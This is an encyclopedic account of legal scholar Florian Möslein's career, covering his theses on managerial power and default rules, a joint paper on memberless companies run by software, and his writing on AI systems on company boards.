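# Florian Möslein: a career in company law and the law of digitalisation

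## Legal training, two books and the first posts, to 2013

Florian Möslein (born 1971) is a German scholar of private and business law who works on companies, contracts and the law of digitalisation. He held a chair at Philipps-Universität Marburg from 2013 to 2026 and has been Professor of Innovation and Law at the University of Vienna since May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *Möslein, Florian* page. Before Marburg, he wrote two long books, one on how far managers may go in running a company and one on legal rules that people may contract out of. His later writing on software and artificial intelligence draws on both.

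### Training in law and business

Möslein first completed an apprenticeship as a bank clerk, according to the biography at the front of his book *Dispositives Recht* (Möslein, 2011). He then studied law in Munich, with stays in Paris and London. He earned the *licence en droit*, the French first degree in law, in Paris in 1996 and, alongside his law studies, a business degree from the FernUniversität Hagen, Germany's distance-learning university, in 1997.

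The Vienna page lists the Hagen degree as a Bachelor of Business Administration, which looks like a translation for foreign readers. The right title is almost certainly "Diplom-Kaufmann", the business degree that German universities awarded before they adopted bachelor's and master's degrees. That title appears in his profile at ECGI, the European Corporate Governance Institute, and in the 2011 book. The heading of the University of Vienna chair's page also includes the abbreviation, in *Univ.-Prof. Dipl.-Kfm. Dr. Florian Möslein, LL.M.*

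German law students finish university with a state examination rather than an ordinary degree. After about two years of practical training in courts, public offices and law firms, they can take a second state examination, which qualifies them to become judges or practising lawyers. According to Möslein's book, he took the two examinations in 1999 and 2001. ECGI gives 1998 as the year he graduated from the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich, but the book is older and closer to its subject, so 1999 is the safer date for the first examination. He also received a master's degree in international business law from University College London in 1999.

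Möslein was qualified to practise as a lawyer by 2001, but a university career also required a doctorate. Möslein wrote the thesis at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law in Hamburg under Klaus J. Hopt, a specialist in company and banking law. The University of Hamburg awarded the degree in 2007.

### Who decides for a company

Möslein's doctoral thesis deals with the power of company managers, as does much of his later work. Readers need to know some basic company law to follow either.

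Suppose a maker of machine tools wants to take over a smaller supplier for 40 million euros. The buyer is the company itself, because a company has legal personality, meaning it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. The company therefore owes the 40 million, and if the purchase ruins it, the shareholders lose what they paid for their shares but not their other property. Somebody still has to read the supplier's accounts and sign the contract, and the law has to determine who.

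If the toolmaker is an AG, the German stock corporation, its management board decides whether to buy the supplier. A separate supervisory board appoints and monitors the managers, and often has to consent to a purchase of this size. The shareholders elect members of the supervisory board and vote on fundamental changes, but they cannot order the managers to make or abandon the purchase, because the Stock Corporation Act requires the management board to lead the company on its own responsibility. In a GmbH, the private limited liability company and the usual form for smaller firms, the members can give the managing directors binding instructions, so they could forbid the deal.

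The drawback of the independence of the AG's board is that the managers are spending what is economically the shareholders' money. A larger company may bring them higher pay and more standing even if the supplier is worth only 25 million. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one person acts for another but knows more and has interests of their own.

German law imposes a duty of care on managers, who must act with the diligence of a prudent businessperson. Here that would mean having the supplier's books examined, getting a valuation and considering what would happen if the supplier lost its largest customer. Managers who neglect this may have to compensate the company personally. But a takeover can fail without anyone having been careless, and judges who know the outcome are poorly placed to assess what looked sensible at the start. German legislators therefore added the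 business judgment rule to the Stock Corporation Act in 2005. Under this rule, a court will not second-guess a business decision if the managers could reasonably believe that they were acting on adequate information and for the good of the company. If the supplier fails two years later, the rule protects the toolmaker's managers provided they looked into the purchase properly and had no private stake in it, such as a spouse who owned the supplier.

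Boards normally delegate some tasks and decisions, so nobody expects them to count a supplier's machines themselves. Board members may rely on accountants and lawyers if they choose them carefully, instruct them properly and supervise their work. They may not delegate the leadership of the company. German lawyers derive this limit from the provision that makes the board independent, because it requires the board to lead on its own responsibility. It is much harder to say where preparing a decision ends and making it begins, and harder still when the adviser is software.

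### The thesis on managers' power (2007)

De Gruyter published Möslein's doctoral thesis, *Grenzen unternehmerischer Leitungsmacht im marktoffenen Verband* (roughly "limits of managerial power in a company open to the market"), in 2007. It runs to about 800 pages and, according to its subtitle, is a study of stock corporation law and takeover law that compares several legal systems within a European framework. According to the publisher's summary of Möslein (2007), the limits of managerial power can be determined only from how the rules on stock corporations and the rules on takeovers work together.

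The reason becomes clear if the toolmaker is instead the target, and a bidder offers to buy its shares. The managers stand to lose their posts, while the shareholders may like the price, so their interests conflict more sharply than in any ordinary transaction. The managers could also resist by selling the most attractive division, issuing new shares to a friendly investor, or buying the supplier after all to make the company too expensive. Under company law, each of these might pass as a business decision.

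Takeovers also act as a check on managers, though. If a board runs a company badly, the share price falls, and someone can buy control cheaply and replace the board. Economists call this the market for corporate control. A legal system that lets managers block bids weakens this check, so it has more reason to constrain managers through duties and approvals inside the company. It can perhaps give them more discretion if it keeps the market open. The thesis links what its summary calls "market and organization law" in this way, and its three parts move from the foundations in company law through European law to managerial power when control changes hands.

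European law gave the question practical importance. The Takeover Directive of 2004 requires the target's board to stay neutral unless the shareholders authorise it to resist, but member states may opt out of that rule. Germany opted out, and its own takeover statute allows the management board to take defensive measures if the supervisory board agrees. A German board and a British one could thus face the same bid with very different powers, which is a good reason to compare legal systems. The argument applies less to the many German stock corporations in which a family or another company holds a controlling block of shares, because no outsider can buy control unless that holder wants to sell. The threat of a takeover does little to discipline these boards, so discipline has to come mostly from internal rules.

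### The habilitation and the book on default rules (2011)

In German-speaking countries, a scholar traditionally needs both a doctorate and a Habilitation before a university can appoint them to a chair. The Habilitation is a second major thesis and examination, through which a faculty grants the licence to teach in named subjects. For example, a CV published by the University of Bayreuth shows that one specialist in public law passed the second state examination in November 2017, completed the Habilitation in January 2022 and obtained a chair in October 2023.

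Möslein began this stage in Florence, as a Jean Monnet Fellow at the European University Institute in 2007–08, and presented first results there in April 2008. A working paper from the same period, which European Sources Online lists for 2009 in *Möslein, Florian*, deals with legal innovation in European contract law and the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a set of model rules that academics had drawn up for Europe. The law faculty of Humboldt University in Berlin considered the finished thesis in the winter of 2010–11. Stefan Grundmann supervised it and Reinhard Singer wrote the second report. The faculty's licence covered civil law, commercial, corporate and business law, European law, comparative law and legal theory.

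The thesis is the book *Dispositives Recht: Zwecke, Strukturen und Methoden* ("Default Rules: Functions, Structures and Methods"), as its title page confirms. It has 640 pages, including about 140 pages of bibliography.

A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise. For example, the members of a GmbH share the profit in proportion to their shares unless the articles set a different split. This statutory rule binds founders who never considered the matter, but one sentence in the articles is enough to change it. Parties cannot opt out of mandatory rules, and some rules fall in between, such as those the parties may change in only one direction. The law of the AG is much closer to the mandatory end than that of the GmbH, since an AG's founders may depart from the Stock Corporation Act only where the act expressly permits it.

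Lawyers had long known that default rules fill gaps in contracts and serve as a model of a fair arrangement against which German courts can judge standard terms. Möslein argues that default rules also help legislators and contracting parties learn from each other. A legislator cannot know what suits every pair of parties, while the parties cannot foresee every dispute and do not know what solutions others have found. A default rule gives them a worked-out solution, which they can keep or replace with one that may be better than anything the legislator had thought of. Legislators and courts can then watch what people do and revise the rule. Möslein therefore sees default law as a means of coordination between the state and the parties, not merely a tool for one or a service to the other. He describes it as a "discovery procedure", Friedrich Hayek's expression for market competition.

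Default rules and private bargaining influence each other. People bargain "in the shadow of the law", as legal scholars have long put it, since both sides know what will apply if they fail to agree. Möslein adds that legislators write default rules in the shadow of opting out, because people contract out of a rule that is too unattractive and it loses its importance. The 2008 financial crisis gave the point some urgency by showing the dangers of unregulated markets. But a legislator who responded with mandatory private law everywhere would endanger private freedom and make the national legal system less attractive than its foreign competitors. Default rules therefore deserved a closer look, since they guide people without compelling them.

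The book compares two models of how people treat default rules. *Homo oeconomicus* weighs costs and benefits and is inclined to opt out whenever another rule would benefit him more. *Homo sociologicus* is guided by social norms, tends to see the statutory rule as the proper one, and is reluctant to change it. Search costs, negotiating costs and ignorance also discourage people from opting out. The discovery argument is weakest here, because if most people keep a rule out of habit, the legislator learns little from their keeping it. To its credit, the book supplies the material for this objection. The argument is most convincing for commercial parties with lawyers, who read the rule and have the means to replace it.

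The last part of the book is about the people who make rules. It covers the limits that the German constitution and European law set on them, and then how default law should cope with innovation, globalisation and the shift of rule-making away from the state. Digital technology is a side issue in the book, but near the end Möslein raises the possibility of a "Regelungs-Wiki", a wiki of legal rules, as a way to develop the idea of a legal code for the information age.

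A Göttingen habilitation thesis of 2010 covered the same subject as Möslein's and was published in the same series, under the title *Begriff und Rechtfertigung abdingbaren Rechts* (2012). In his foreword, Möslein treats the coincidence as lucky and says it led to a useful exchange. The University of Marburg later described his thesis on its *Research* page as an important basis for research on rule-making, meaning the choice between default and mandatory rules, abstract and concrete rules, and statute and contract.

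### St. Gallen, Bremen and the visits abroad

Grants funded much of this work. The German Research Foundation paid for a position of Möslein's own from 2009, and the Volkswagen Foundation added a Schumpeter Fellowship in 2010. The fellowship was based at Humboldt University, according to the author's note in Max-EuP 2012's *Florian Möslein*, part of an online encyclopedia of European private law. Möslein was also an associate member of the Munich Center on Governance, according to its *Prof. Dr. Florian Möslein* page.

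Möslein took up his first professorial post, also in 2010, at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, in a research area on enterprise, law, innovation and risk. The 2011 book lists the post as an assistant professorship of company law, while ECGI and the encyclopedia give his title as "Associate Professor". The difference could reflect a promotion or a loose translation. In 2011 he was also a visiting fellow at the universities of Sydney and Melbourne.

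Möslein then held a professorship at the University of Bremen. ECGI mentions it without a date, and the Vienna CV omits both St. Gallen and Bremen, going straight from the Habilitation to Marburg. He signed the foreword of *Dispositives Recht* from Munich and St. Gallen in the summer of 2011, and the Marburg chair began in 2013, so he was very probably in Bremen between those dates and cannot have been there much longer than two years.

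## The Marburg chair and the paper on companies run by software, 2013 to 2017

From 2013, Möslein held the chair for German civil law and German and European business law at Marburg. He and his research assistants taught and wrote about companies, capital markets, banking, contracts, European law, comparative law and legal theory, according to the University of Marburg's *Prof. Dr. Florian Möslein, LL.M.(London)* page. The chair belonged to the university's institute for commercial, business and labour law and later formed the core of IRDi, the digital law institute.

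Research at the chair had three themes: innovation and digitalisation, the social responsibility of companies, and the methods of rule-making. The research on rule-making built on the book on default rules. The chair treated rule-making as the way to solve the problems that the other two themes raised. It relied heavily on economic analysis of law and compared German law with European and foreign law.

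In 2014 Möslein was a visiting fellow at Berkeley and Stanford, according to ECGI. By 2017 he was writing about algorithms. An early example is an article that year, with a co-author named Lordt, on robo-advice, or automated investment advice. A typical robo-adviser asks customers about their savings and appetite for risk, and a program turns the answers into a proposed portfolio. The legal difficulty is that legislators wrote the rules on investment advice with human advisers in mind. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, took the view in *Robo-advice* (2017) that essentially the same requirements apply online as in a branch or over the telephone. A website may be giving investment advice in the legal sense if customers can use it to get personalised information, compare products and trade. This was a modest step towards algorithms for a company lawyer, because an investment firm is still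 responsible for the program.

### A company that acts through a program

*Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) considered a program with no such firm behind it. Möslein wrote the paper with Shawn Bayern of Florida State University, Thomas Burri and Daniel Häusermann of St. Gallen, and Thomas Grant and Richard Williams of Cambridge. They circulated it in 2016 and published it the next year in an American law journal, with a German version, *Gesellschaftsrecht und autonome Systeme im Rechtsvergleich* (2017), in a Swiss one. The University of St. Gallen paid for a workshop in Munich and files the German version under "Law, Innovation and Risk", the research area in which Möslein had worked at the university, so he most likely joined the project through St. Gallen.

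The six co-authors state that they contributed equally. Möslein was the only one at a German university and very probably drafted the German part, but all six are responsible for it. They take no position on whether companies run by software are desirable. In a short summary, *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*, Burri described the intended readers as people "interested in, encouraged by, or alarmed at" the possibility.

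The basic idea came from Bayern (2014), who pointed out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank account in a person's name. The software still lacks legal personality, so it cannot own a server or sue a customer who does not pay. Bayern proposed giving it the use of a company.

The solution relies on the company's founding agreement, which usually defines whose decision counts as the company's. For example, it may provide that the company buys a building if two of its three managers sign. It can also provide that the company accepts every order that a certain program accepts. Bayern and colleagues call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle", under which an agreement can adopt the state or output of any physical system as the act of the company. The program does not have to be intelligent.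 A court only has to establish what the program did and enforce the agreement, without deciding whether the program has a will of its own.

One of the paper's examples is an automated cloud-storage service. Customers pay online, perhaps in cryptocurrency, and the program uses the money to reserve space with providers such as Amazon or Oracle. It also retrieves files on request. The founder could house this service in a US limited liability company (LLC) in five steps:

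1. The founder registers an LLC with a US state and becomes its only member.
2. The founder enters into an operating agreement, the contract that governs how the company behaves.
3. The agreement provides that the company does whatever the storage program determines, within any limits the founder wants to set. When the program accepts a payment, the company has made a contract with the customer. When the program reserves space, the company has bought it.
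4. The founder transfers to the company any equipment on which the service runs.
5. The founder withdraws, and the company carries on without members.

From then on, a customer whose files disappear has a claim against the company, as they would against any other storage firm. The profits stay in the company because it has no member to take them out. The state can still regulate the company, and creditors can still sue it. A company that ignores a lawsuit is likely to lose by default, so Bayern (2019) suggested in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

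The withdrawal in step 5 is the contentious part. State laws commonly dissolve an LLC that stays without members for too long. New York's statute sets the limit at 180 days but lets the operating agreement provide for another period, and Bayern and colleagues take this to mean that the founder can extend it. On that reading, the time limit is a default rule, the kind of rule Möslein's 2011 book is about, and the software company exists because its founder has opted out of it. Möslein argued there that legislators can learn from what people do with such freedom, and the software company is a strong example of a use that no legislator had in mind.

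### The memberless GmbH

German lawyers had discussed the memberless company, which they call the *Keinmann-GmbH* or "no-man GmbH", long before anyone thought of using software to run one. It has had little practical importance. Nobody can found one, because the GmbH Act requires at least one founder. But German law has allowed one-member companies since 1980, and such a company can lose its member later. It might buy the member's shares, inherit them under the member's will, declare them forfeited because the member has not paid for them, or redeem (cancel) them.

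Lawyers disagree about what happens next. Max Hachenburg, who published on the problem in 1915, thought the company could survive indefinitely as a shell. Others considered a memberless GmbH impossible and concluded that any transaction that would produce one must be void. Inheritance is a problem for their view, because the shares then pass to the company by law rather than through a transaction. The prevailing view is that a memberless GmbH can exist, but only for a transitional period before its dissolution. Some supporters of this view think dissolution starts automatically unless there is a resolution to continue the company, while others think there is only a duty to start it. Automatic dissolution has the advantage of setting a clear date and avoids the question of how long a company may go without members.

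Bayern and colleagues found three main objections to letting a memberless GmbH exist permanently. The first is that a company composed of members cannot do without them, an argument they fairly call somewhat circular. The second is that founders could use such a company to evade the law on foundations. The third, which they consider the most important, is that a memberless company has no functioning body to take decisions, and that an organisation that cannot decide anything should not have legal personality.

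They reply that software could make the missing decisions. The storage program already accepts customers and buys capacity, so the company could still act after its last member left. The company would give the program legal personality and gain a decision-maker in return. This is the most original part of the paper, because it connects a century-old doctrinal puzzle with a debate about rights for machines that German legal philosophers and constitutional lawyers had been conducting separately.

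§ 6(2) of the GmbH Act is an obstacle to this reply. A GmbH deals with the outside world through its managing directors. Only "a natural person of full legal capacity" can be one, according to the *Limited Liability Companies Act*, the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's English translation of the statute. The program could therefore take over at most the members' decisions, while a human director continued to sign the contracts. If that director resigned, the program would have to appoint another, and it is doubtful whether that appointment would be valid. The paper mentions that some lawyers considered the restriction unconstitutional, but that the Federal Constitutional Court had recently upheld a similar one. In any case, the challenge was on behalf of legal persons such as companies. Even if it had succeeded, a program would not have qualified, because it is not a legal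 person.

The reply also does not address the objection about foundations. A foundation is a fund with no owners, dedicated to a purpose, and German law imposes safeguards on anyone who wants to create one. In the commentary Scholz (2018), *GmbH-Gesetz*, Georg Bitter rejects the memberless GmbH as a permanent state because members could otherwise set up what is in substance a private foundation without those safeguards. A capable program makes this objection stronger because it lets what would otherwise be an inactive shell operate. A storage company that follows its absent founder's instructions for decades works very much like a foundation.

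On Bitter's view, the founder of the storage service probably could not create a memberless GmbH. If the company bought the founder's last share, the purchase would be void and the founder would still be a member. If the company inherited the share, it would be dissolved, and Bitter sees room for argument only about whether this would happen at once or after a short period in which the directors could try to sell a share. He prefers immediate dissolution because nothing in the law indicates how long the period should be. A dissolved GmbH continues to exist while the liquidators wind it up, so the storage company could return its customers' files and pay its suppliers, but it could not stay in business indefinitely.

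The paper is not quite consistent on whether a human member is needed. The German part ends with the claim that current law "presents the possibility" of a program using a memberless GmbH, but the general conclusion is that a human member must be there to "chaperone" it. The general conclusion is closer to the prevailing law.

Bayern and colleagues also wrongly state that the sole member of a GmbH must be a natural person. They cite § 1 of the Act, but its wording is only "one person or several persons", whereas § 6(2), on directors, uses the term "natural person". The Act's model form for founding a single-member company includes a note on how to complete it "in the case of legal persons". Scholz also discusses a common arrangement in which a limited partnership is the sole member of a GmbH, and Bitter does not regard that GmbH as memberless.

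The mistake matters because the correct rule allows a route that is missing from the German part of the paper. The GmbH need not lose its member if that member is a company run by software, such as the American LLC. The GmbH would still need a human managing director, and a German court might not accept the LLC. Bitter points out that the limited partnership has partners who act independently, so a chain of companies with no such people at the end might not satisfy him either.

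### Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the American critics

Swiss and British law were more permissive in some respects, though neither matched American LLC law. Swiss companies must keep at least one member and one human director or manager. A Swiss foundation has no members, so the storage program could operate through one if the foundation's stated purpose benefited somebody. The foundation would need a board of human trustees, normally at least three, who might be liable for decisions they left to the program, and a public authority would supervise it permanently. A British company also needs a human director, but a British limited liability partnership does not. Its two members can be companies, which may agree to adopt a program's acts as the partnership's own. If both members withdrew at the same time, the partnership would not end automatically, but a creditor could ask a court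 to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off because nobody would be left to authenticate its accounts.

Matthew Scherer challenged even the American construction, first in a series of blog posts in 2017 and then in an article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argued that a company without members is no longer an LLC, because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". He also expected courts to reject the scheme as absurd, even if the literal wording allowed it.

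Bayern, writing on his own, replied in the 2019 essay that a definition does not override the operative rules of a statute, and that New York's rules on dissolution expressly provide for LLCs that temporarily have no members. Virginia allows people to form an LLC before it has any members. If a court still insisted on members, the founder could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then leave both. In response to the objection that the result would be absurd, Bayern argued that a challenge would probably come only after the company had done a good deal of business. If a robot's LLC had bought a house for $350,000 and the neighbours sued eight months later, when the house was worth $390,000, he could see no principle of justice that would require a court to undo the sale.

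Bayern is more convincing than Scherer on definitions. His examples are less convincing on permanence, because legislators wrote these provisions for short gaps and for companies waiting to be used, and a court could accept those cases without accepting a company designed never to have members again. Scherer's point about definitions resembles the German objection that a membership company must have members. Bayern's answer does not work in Germany, because it depends on a freedom to contract out of dissolution that the prevailing German view rejects.

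LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepted Bayern's reading of the law and was alarmed by it. He expected companies run by software to do best in crime, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people because software cannot go to prison. A ban would be difficult to enforce because American states compete for company registrations, often do not know who controls the companies they register, and allow companies to move elsewhere. Bayern largely put off discussing the dangers, but said that lawmakers should respond to actual abuse, not to the absence of members. He also argued that one permissive state would be enough, because the others would recognise its companies. This recognition supports his legal argument, but it was also much of what worried LoPucki.

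In the 2017 paper, Bayern and colleagues had themselves raised doubts about basing a lasting company on rules meant for winding one up, and asked whether the law should set time limits. They also considered whether a company without people could claim constitutional rights. A court might grant it the same rights as any other company, or none, on the theory that companies have rights only because human beings act through them. It might also compromise by protecting the company's property but not its political speech. In 2016, Möslein had already written with Thorsten Kingreen about the US Supreme Court's *Hobby Lobby* decision on the religious freedom of profit-making companies.

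In an ordinary company with human members and directors, a program could also become so useful that the directors routinely followed it. The programmers might then have more real influence over the company than its board, and company law has almost no rules about programmers. Bayern and colleagues thought the managers' existing duty of care could probably deal with this problem, although it might take more than one lawsuit to work out how.

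## Artificial intelligence on company boards: the argument of 2017 and its critics

After the joint paper on memberless companies, Möslein turned to ordinary companies with shareholders and a board. In *Robots in the Boardroom* (2017), he asked what happens to company law when directors rely on artificial intelligence or give up their seats to it. The working paper became a book chapter in 2018, and he revised the chapter in 2025. A German counterpart, *Digitalisierung im Gesellschaftsrecht*, appeared in the business law journal ZIP in 2018, and German company lawyers have mostly responded to that version.

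Möslein thought company lawyers were focusing on the wrong part of digitalisation. In 2016 an expert group advising the European Commission had defined digitalisation as electronic communication, which he compared to "some sort of telephone or fax message 4.0". He considered software that takes part in decisions a much greater challenge. He expected it to matter most on the board, because directors take a company's most complex decisions, while shareholders usually choose between two options, such as yes or no.

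### Vital

In May 2014 the press reported that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, had appointed an algorithm called Vital ("Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences") to its board. The program searched historical data for trends that people might miss. It helped to approve investments in Insilico Medicine, which develops computer-assisted drug discovery, and Pathway Pharmaceuticals, which rates personalised cancer therapies.

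Möslein corrected the reports that Vital could vote on investments like the human directors. It did not have an equal vote on all the firm's financial decisions and was never a director under Hong Kong law. The human directors treated it as a board member with observer status. Strohn (2018), in *Die Rolle des Aufsichtsrats beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, still credited Vital with full voting rights, but Möslein's version is more reliable because it rests on an interview with Dmitry Kaminskiy, the partner who created the program. A colleague of Kaminskiy's admitted that Vital was not yet what one would call AI.

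### Delegating decisions to AI

Möslein found no statute or judgment on whether directors may delegate decisions to AI, so he reasoned from the rules on delegating to people. His doctoral thesis had already compared these rules across countries. The footnotes of the 2017 paper cite the thesis for the law on delegation, and cite the same eight pages of it three times for what directors must know before they decide.

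The model articles for British companies, a standard set of internal rules, allow directors to delegate their powers to "such person or committee" as they think fit. Read literally, this excludes a computer program. Möslein instead interpreted the clause by its purpose, which is to let directors organise management efficiently, and concluded that it could cover machines too. He thought the same reasoning would probably work in other countries.

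Directors who delegate to an AI system face the same limits as when they delegate to people. They must keep the core of management for themselves and supervise the rest. Most legal systems leave that core vague, but Swiss legislative materials include in it setting the company's strategic goals, choosing the means and checking progress. To supervise a system, directors need a basic understanding of how it works, but they need not understand every line of code. Borrowing from German rules on algorithmic trading, Möslein said that they must also make sure the system is stable, causes no fundamental management errors and complies with the law.

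The management board of the toolmaker that wants to buy a supplier for 40 million euros might give an AI system the supplier's accounts and 6,000 contracts. The system finds that the largest customer may cancel if the supplier changes hands, values the business at 43 million and recommends the purchase. On Möslein's approach, the board may leave the reading and the valuation to the system if it chose the system carefully and checks the results, but it must decide for itself whether to buy. It could not resolve in advance to buy every supplier the system recommends. Lieder (2022), in *From Corporate Governance to Algorithm Governance*, likewise considers such a blanket commitment incompatible with the board's responsibility.

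Möslein is less clear about how much checking this involves. He writes that supervision seems to require humans to double-check any decision an AI makes. Taken literally, this would mean rereading the 6,000 contracts, and the delegation would save nothing. The standard he gives next, general oversight of the choice of system and its activities, is looser and more workable. In Lieder's more detailed version, the board should test the system in the company's own setting, know what range of results it can produce, and be able to recognise an implausible one.

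The more serious objection comes from Langenbucher (2023), who doubts in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Leitungsentscheidung des Vorstands* that preparing a decision can always be separated from taking it. She reports that Möslein's ZIP article treated preparation by AI as harmless but insisted that the board remain "Herr des Verfahrens", or master of the process. But if the toolmaker's managers trust the system and it values the supplier at 43 million, their vote may be a formality.

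Langenbucher therefore reads the ban on delegating management narrowly. A board would violate it only by giving up its power to decide altogether, for example under rules of procedure that oblige it to carry out whatever an AI determines. Otherwise, she wants courts to examine a decision more closely the more the board relied on AI and the less the decision was a matter of business judgement. A drug company that decided to develop a new medicine after learning of protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold would face little scrutiny, because its managers weighed the risk themselves. A bank that left most of its legally required risk control to an AI would face the strictest scrutiny. The toolmaker's purchase is a business decision, so a court would start out lenient and become stricter if the managers had simply adopted the recommendation.

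This is a better description of how boards decide, and it stops managers from protecting themselves with an empty vote. But directors cannot be sure how closely a court will look until somebody sues them. Möslein's line is easier to follow, though also easier to satisfy on paper.

Some German authors would forbid boards to use AI whose results nobody can explain. Langenbucher rejects this, relying on the Federal Court of Justice's *Ision* decision about directors who take legal advice. Directors do not have to be better lawyers than their adviser, but they must compare the advice with their own knowledge and experience. When directors use AI, she thinks their experience is most useful for questioning the data. If the toolmaker's system was trained on prices from years of cheap credit, the managers should notice that 43 million looks high when loans are expensive, even if they cannot follow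 the calculation.

### A duty to use AI

Möslein then asked whether directors might have to use AI. Company law requires them to act on adequate information, but not to collect everything available, since information costs money and deciding how much to buy is itself a business decision. Courts do enforce a minimum. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a well-known American case, the court found that directors had breached their duties by preparing a decision badly, not by the decision itself.

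The comparison again came from the thesis, where the standard seemed relatively strict in Italy, Austria and Switzerland, and more generous in England and the United States. A duty to use AI should therefore emerge sooner in the stricter countries, although Möslein does not draw this conclusion.

He argues that if AI is better at turning large amounts of data into predictions, the duty to be informed may become a duty to obtain those predictions. He did not think this duty existed yet in 2017. The systems were expensive, companies had to adapt them to their needs, and their predictions were not always better than human ones. But the more boards used AI, the more its use would become the accepted standard, and the harder it would be to defend a board that did not use it.

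Suppose the toolmaker's managers had relied on accountants who read a sample of the contracts and missed the cancellation clause. The company bought the supplier, and the largest customer left. If careful buyers still rely on samples, the business judgment rule should protect the managers. Once most buyers use software to check every contract, the managers will struggle to show that they could reasonably consider a sample adequate. The duty is relatively likely to arise in takeovers because, as Lieder notes, companies already use AI to check documents before mergers.

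Möslein calls this a duty to "delegate", but his argument supports at most a duty to consult the system. A board that obtains the system's valuation and rejects it for good reasons has informed itself as well as one that accepts it.

Lieder accepts the duty only in exceptional cases, depending on industry standards, the amount of data and the complexity of the calculation. He also allows a board to reject AI as too risky, provided it does so consciously. Strohn thought that doing without self-learning systems altogether was the safest course, and for some companies also the most sensible. This caution seems excessive for the toolmaker's contracts, because a lawyer can check any clause the software finds. It is more justified for systems that keep changing after a company installs them.

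A standard based on common practice has its own weakness, because popularity is poor evidence of quality. If every buyer in an industry used a valuation system trained on the same past sales, they could all overpay, and each could defend itself by pointing out that the others did the same.

A duty for directors to use AI is still a prediction by legal scholars. Lieder and Langenbucher cite academic writing in support of it, including Möslein's ZIP article, but no judgment that imposed such a duty. In 2023 Langenbucher still described the legal framework for AI-supported board decisions as being at its very beginning.

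### An AI as a director

Appointing AI to a board differs from using it there, because the law sets conditions for who may be a director. In most of the countries Möslein examined, at least some directors must be natural persons, or human beings. Britain requires at least one human director, while Delaware and California require every director to be human. Liechtenstein allows legal entities on boards. European banking law also requires directors to be of "good repute", which he thought would be particularly hard for a machine to acquire.

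Möslein concludes that German law excludes an AI director, but for the AG he cites the wrong provision, § 93(3) of the Stock Corporation Act. § 93 governs directors' duty of care and liability. The correct provision is § 76(3), which limits the management board to natural persons of full legal capacity. *Der Menschenvorbehalt* (Ponßen 2024), a doctoral thesis on whether company management should remain reserved for humans, quotes this rule. § 100(1) contains the equivalent rule for the supervisory board. The mistake does not affect Möslein's conclusion.

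Möslein did see a way around such rules in more permissive countries. An AI could operate through its own company, as in the joint paper on memberless companies, and that company could become a director of another. He concluded that robots might then be "true" legal directors, although strictly speaking the director would be the AI's company. He knew of no robot that was a director in the legal sense.

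Armour and Eidenmueller (2019), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, found more legal room for companies without human directors. The Cayman Islands do not require any director to be human, and on one reading of Delaware law a company can do without a board. Armour and Eidenmueller expected the first such companies to be subsidiaries with a single narrow task. A taxi firm might put each driverless taxi into a separate company, whose software would accept orders and send bills. If a taxi injured somebody, its company might have too little money to pay, and there would be no human director to hold responsible.

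Lieder opposes changing German law to admit AI directors, because neither algorithms nor legal persons can bear personal responsibility for managing a company. He also argued that the algorithms of 2022 could not make value judgements of their own. Unlike his argument about responsibility, this one weakens as the technology improves.

The original reasons for the German rule were weaker. Ponßen traces it to the Stock Corporation Act of 1937 and drafts from the Weimar Republic. Legislators said little more than that the office by its nature required personal activity, yet the same Act allowed a legal person to take the board's place as liquidator. The rule is therefore a policy choice that legislators could reverse, but responsibility is a good reason to keep it. If a reckless purchase ruins the toolmaker, the company cannot compensate itself, whereas it can claim damages from a human manager.

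### Control before and after the event

Möslein finally asked whether company law would still work if a country allowed robo-directors, his term for AI systems that sit on the board. Much of the law relies on incentives such as liability and performance pay, which do not influence a machine that has no money and no desire for it. Rules against self-dealing would also matter less, because a machine has no personal interest in diverting the company's assets.

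Möslein therefore expected a shift from ex-post to ex-ante control. Courts now judge a director's conduct afterwards, but someone could inspect a robo-director's program before its appointment and require safeguards against breaking the law. He thought a "straightforward analysis" of its code would make its future compliance much easier to foresee than a human's.

That may be true of a program with fixed rules, such as one that accepts every order paid in advance, but it is not true of a system that learns. Strohn pointed out that such a system changes its original algorithm as it corrects its mistakes, so even the programmer cannot predict how it will develop. A neural network's behaviour also depends mostly on numbers set during training, and reading the code reveals little about them. Möslein acknowledged that a robo-director's incentives would depend on machine learning as well as on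 code, and Strohn cites the ZIP article on the "black box" between a system's input and output.

Ex-ante control is still possible, but it would have to consist largely of testing, and it cannot replace control afterwards. Armour and Eidenmueller combine the two, suggesting that a fully automated company might have to submit its algorithms for assessment, accept liability for the harm they cause even without fault, and carry compulsory insurance. Liability and insurance would at least provide money for the victims of a failure that the assessment had missed.

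Möslein also worried about who would do the checking. Shareholders, supervisory boards and company law judges lack the technical knowledge, so the task might go to a state agency, which he saw as a threat to private autonomy and entrepreneurial freedom. For example, an agency that had to approve the toolmaker's robo-director would be tempted to examine how much debt the system accepts for the sake of growth, a decision the business judgment rule leaves to managers. Prior approval could again give the state a say in such decisions before the company had done anything wrong.

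He left this problem for later work. Lieder saw no need at the time for strict AI rules specifically for companies and counted the ZIP article among the writings that went further. He preferred that boards disclose in their corporate governance reports how they use and monitor AI.

Karl Döding, a researcher at the Hamburg institute where Möslein had written his own thesis, questions the idea that robo-directors would have fewer conflicts of interest. In his doctoral thesis, published in 2026, he finds that an AI director merely moves the conflict between shareholders and managers to a more technical level, according to the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law's *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026). An AI director also gives a controlling shareholder a new source of power over the minority. If one family controlled the toolmaker and also owned the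 supplier, it could make sure that the system valued such businesses generously. The other shareholders would then overpay, even though the system itself would gain nothing from the purchase.

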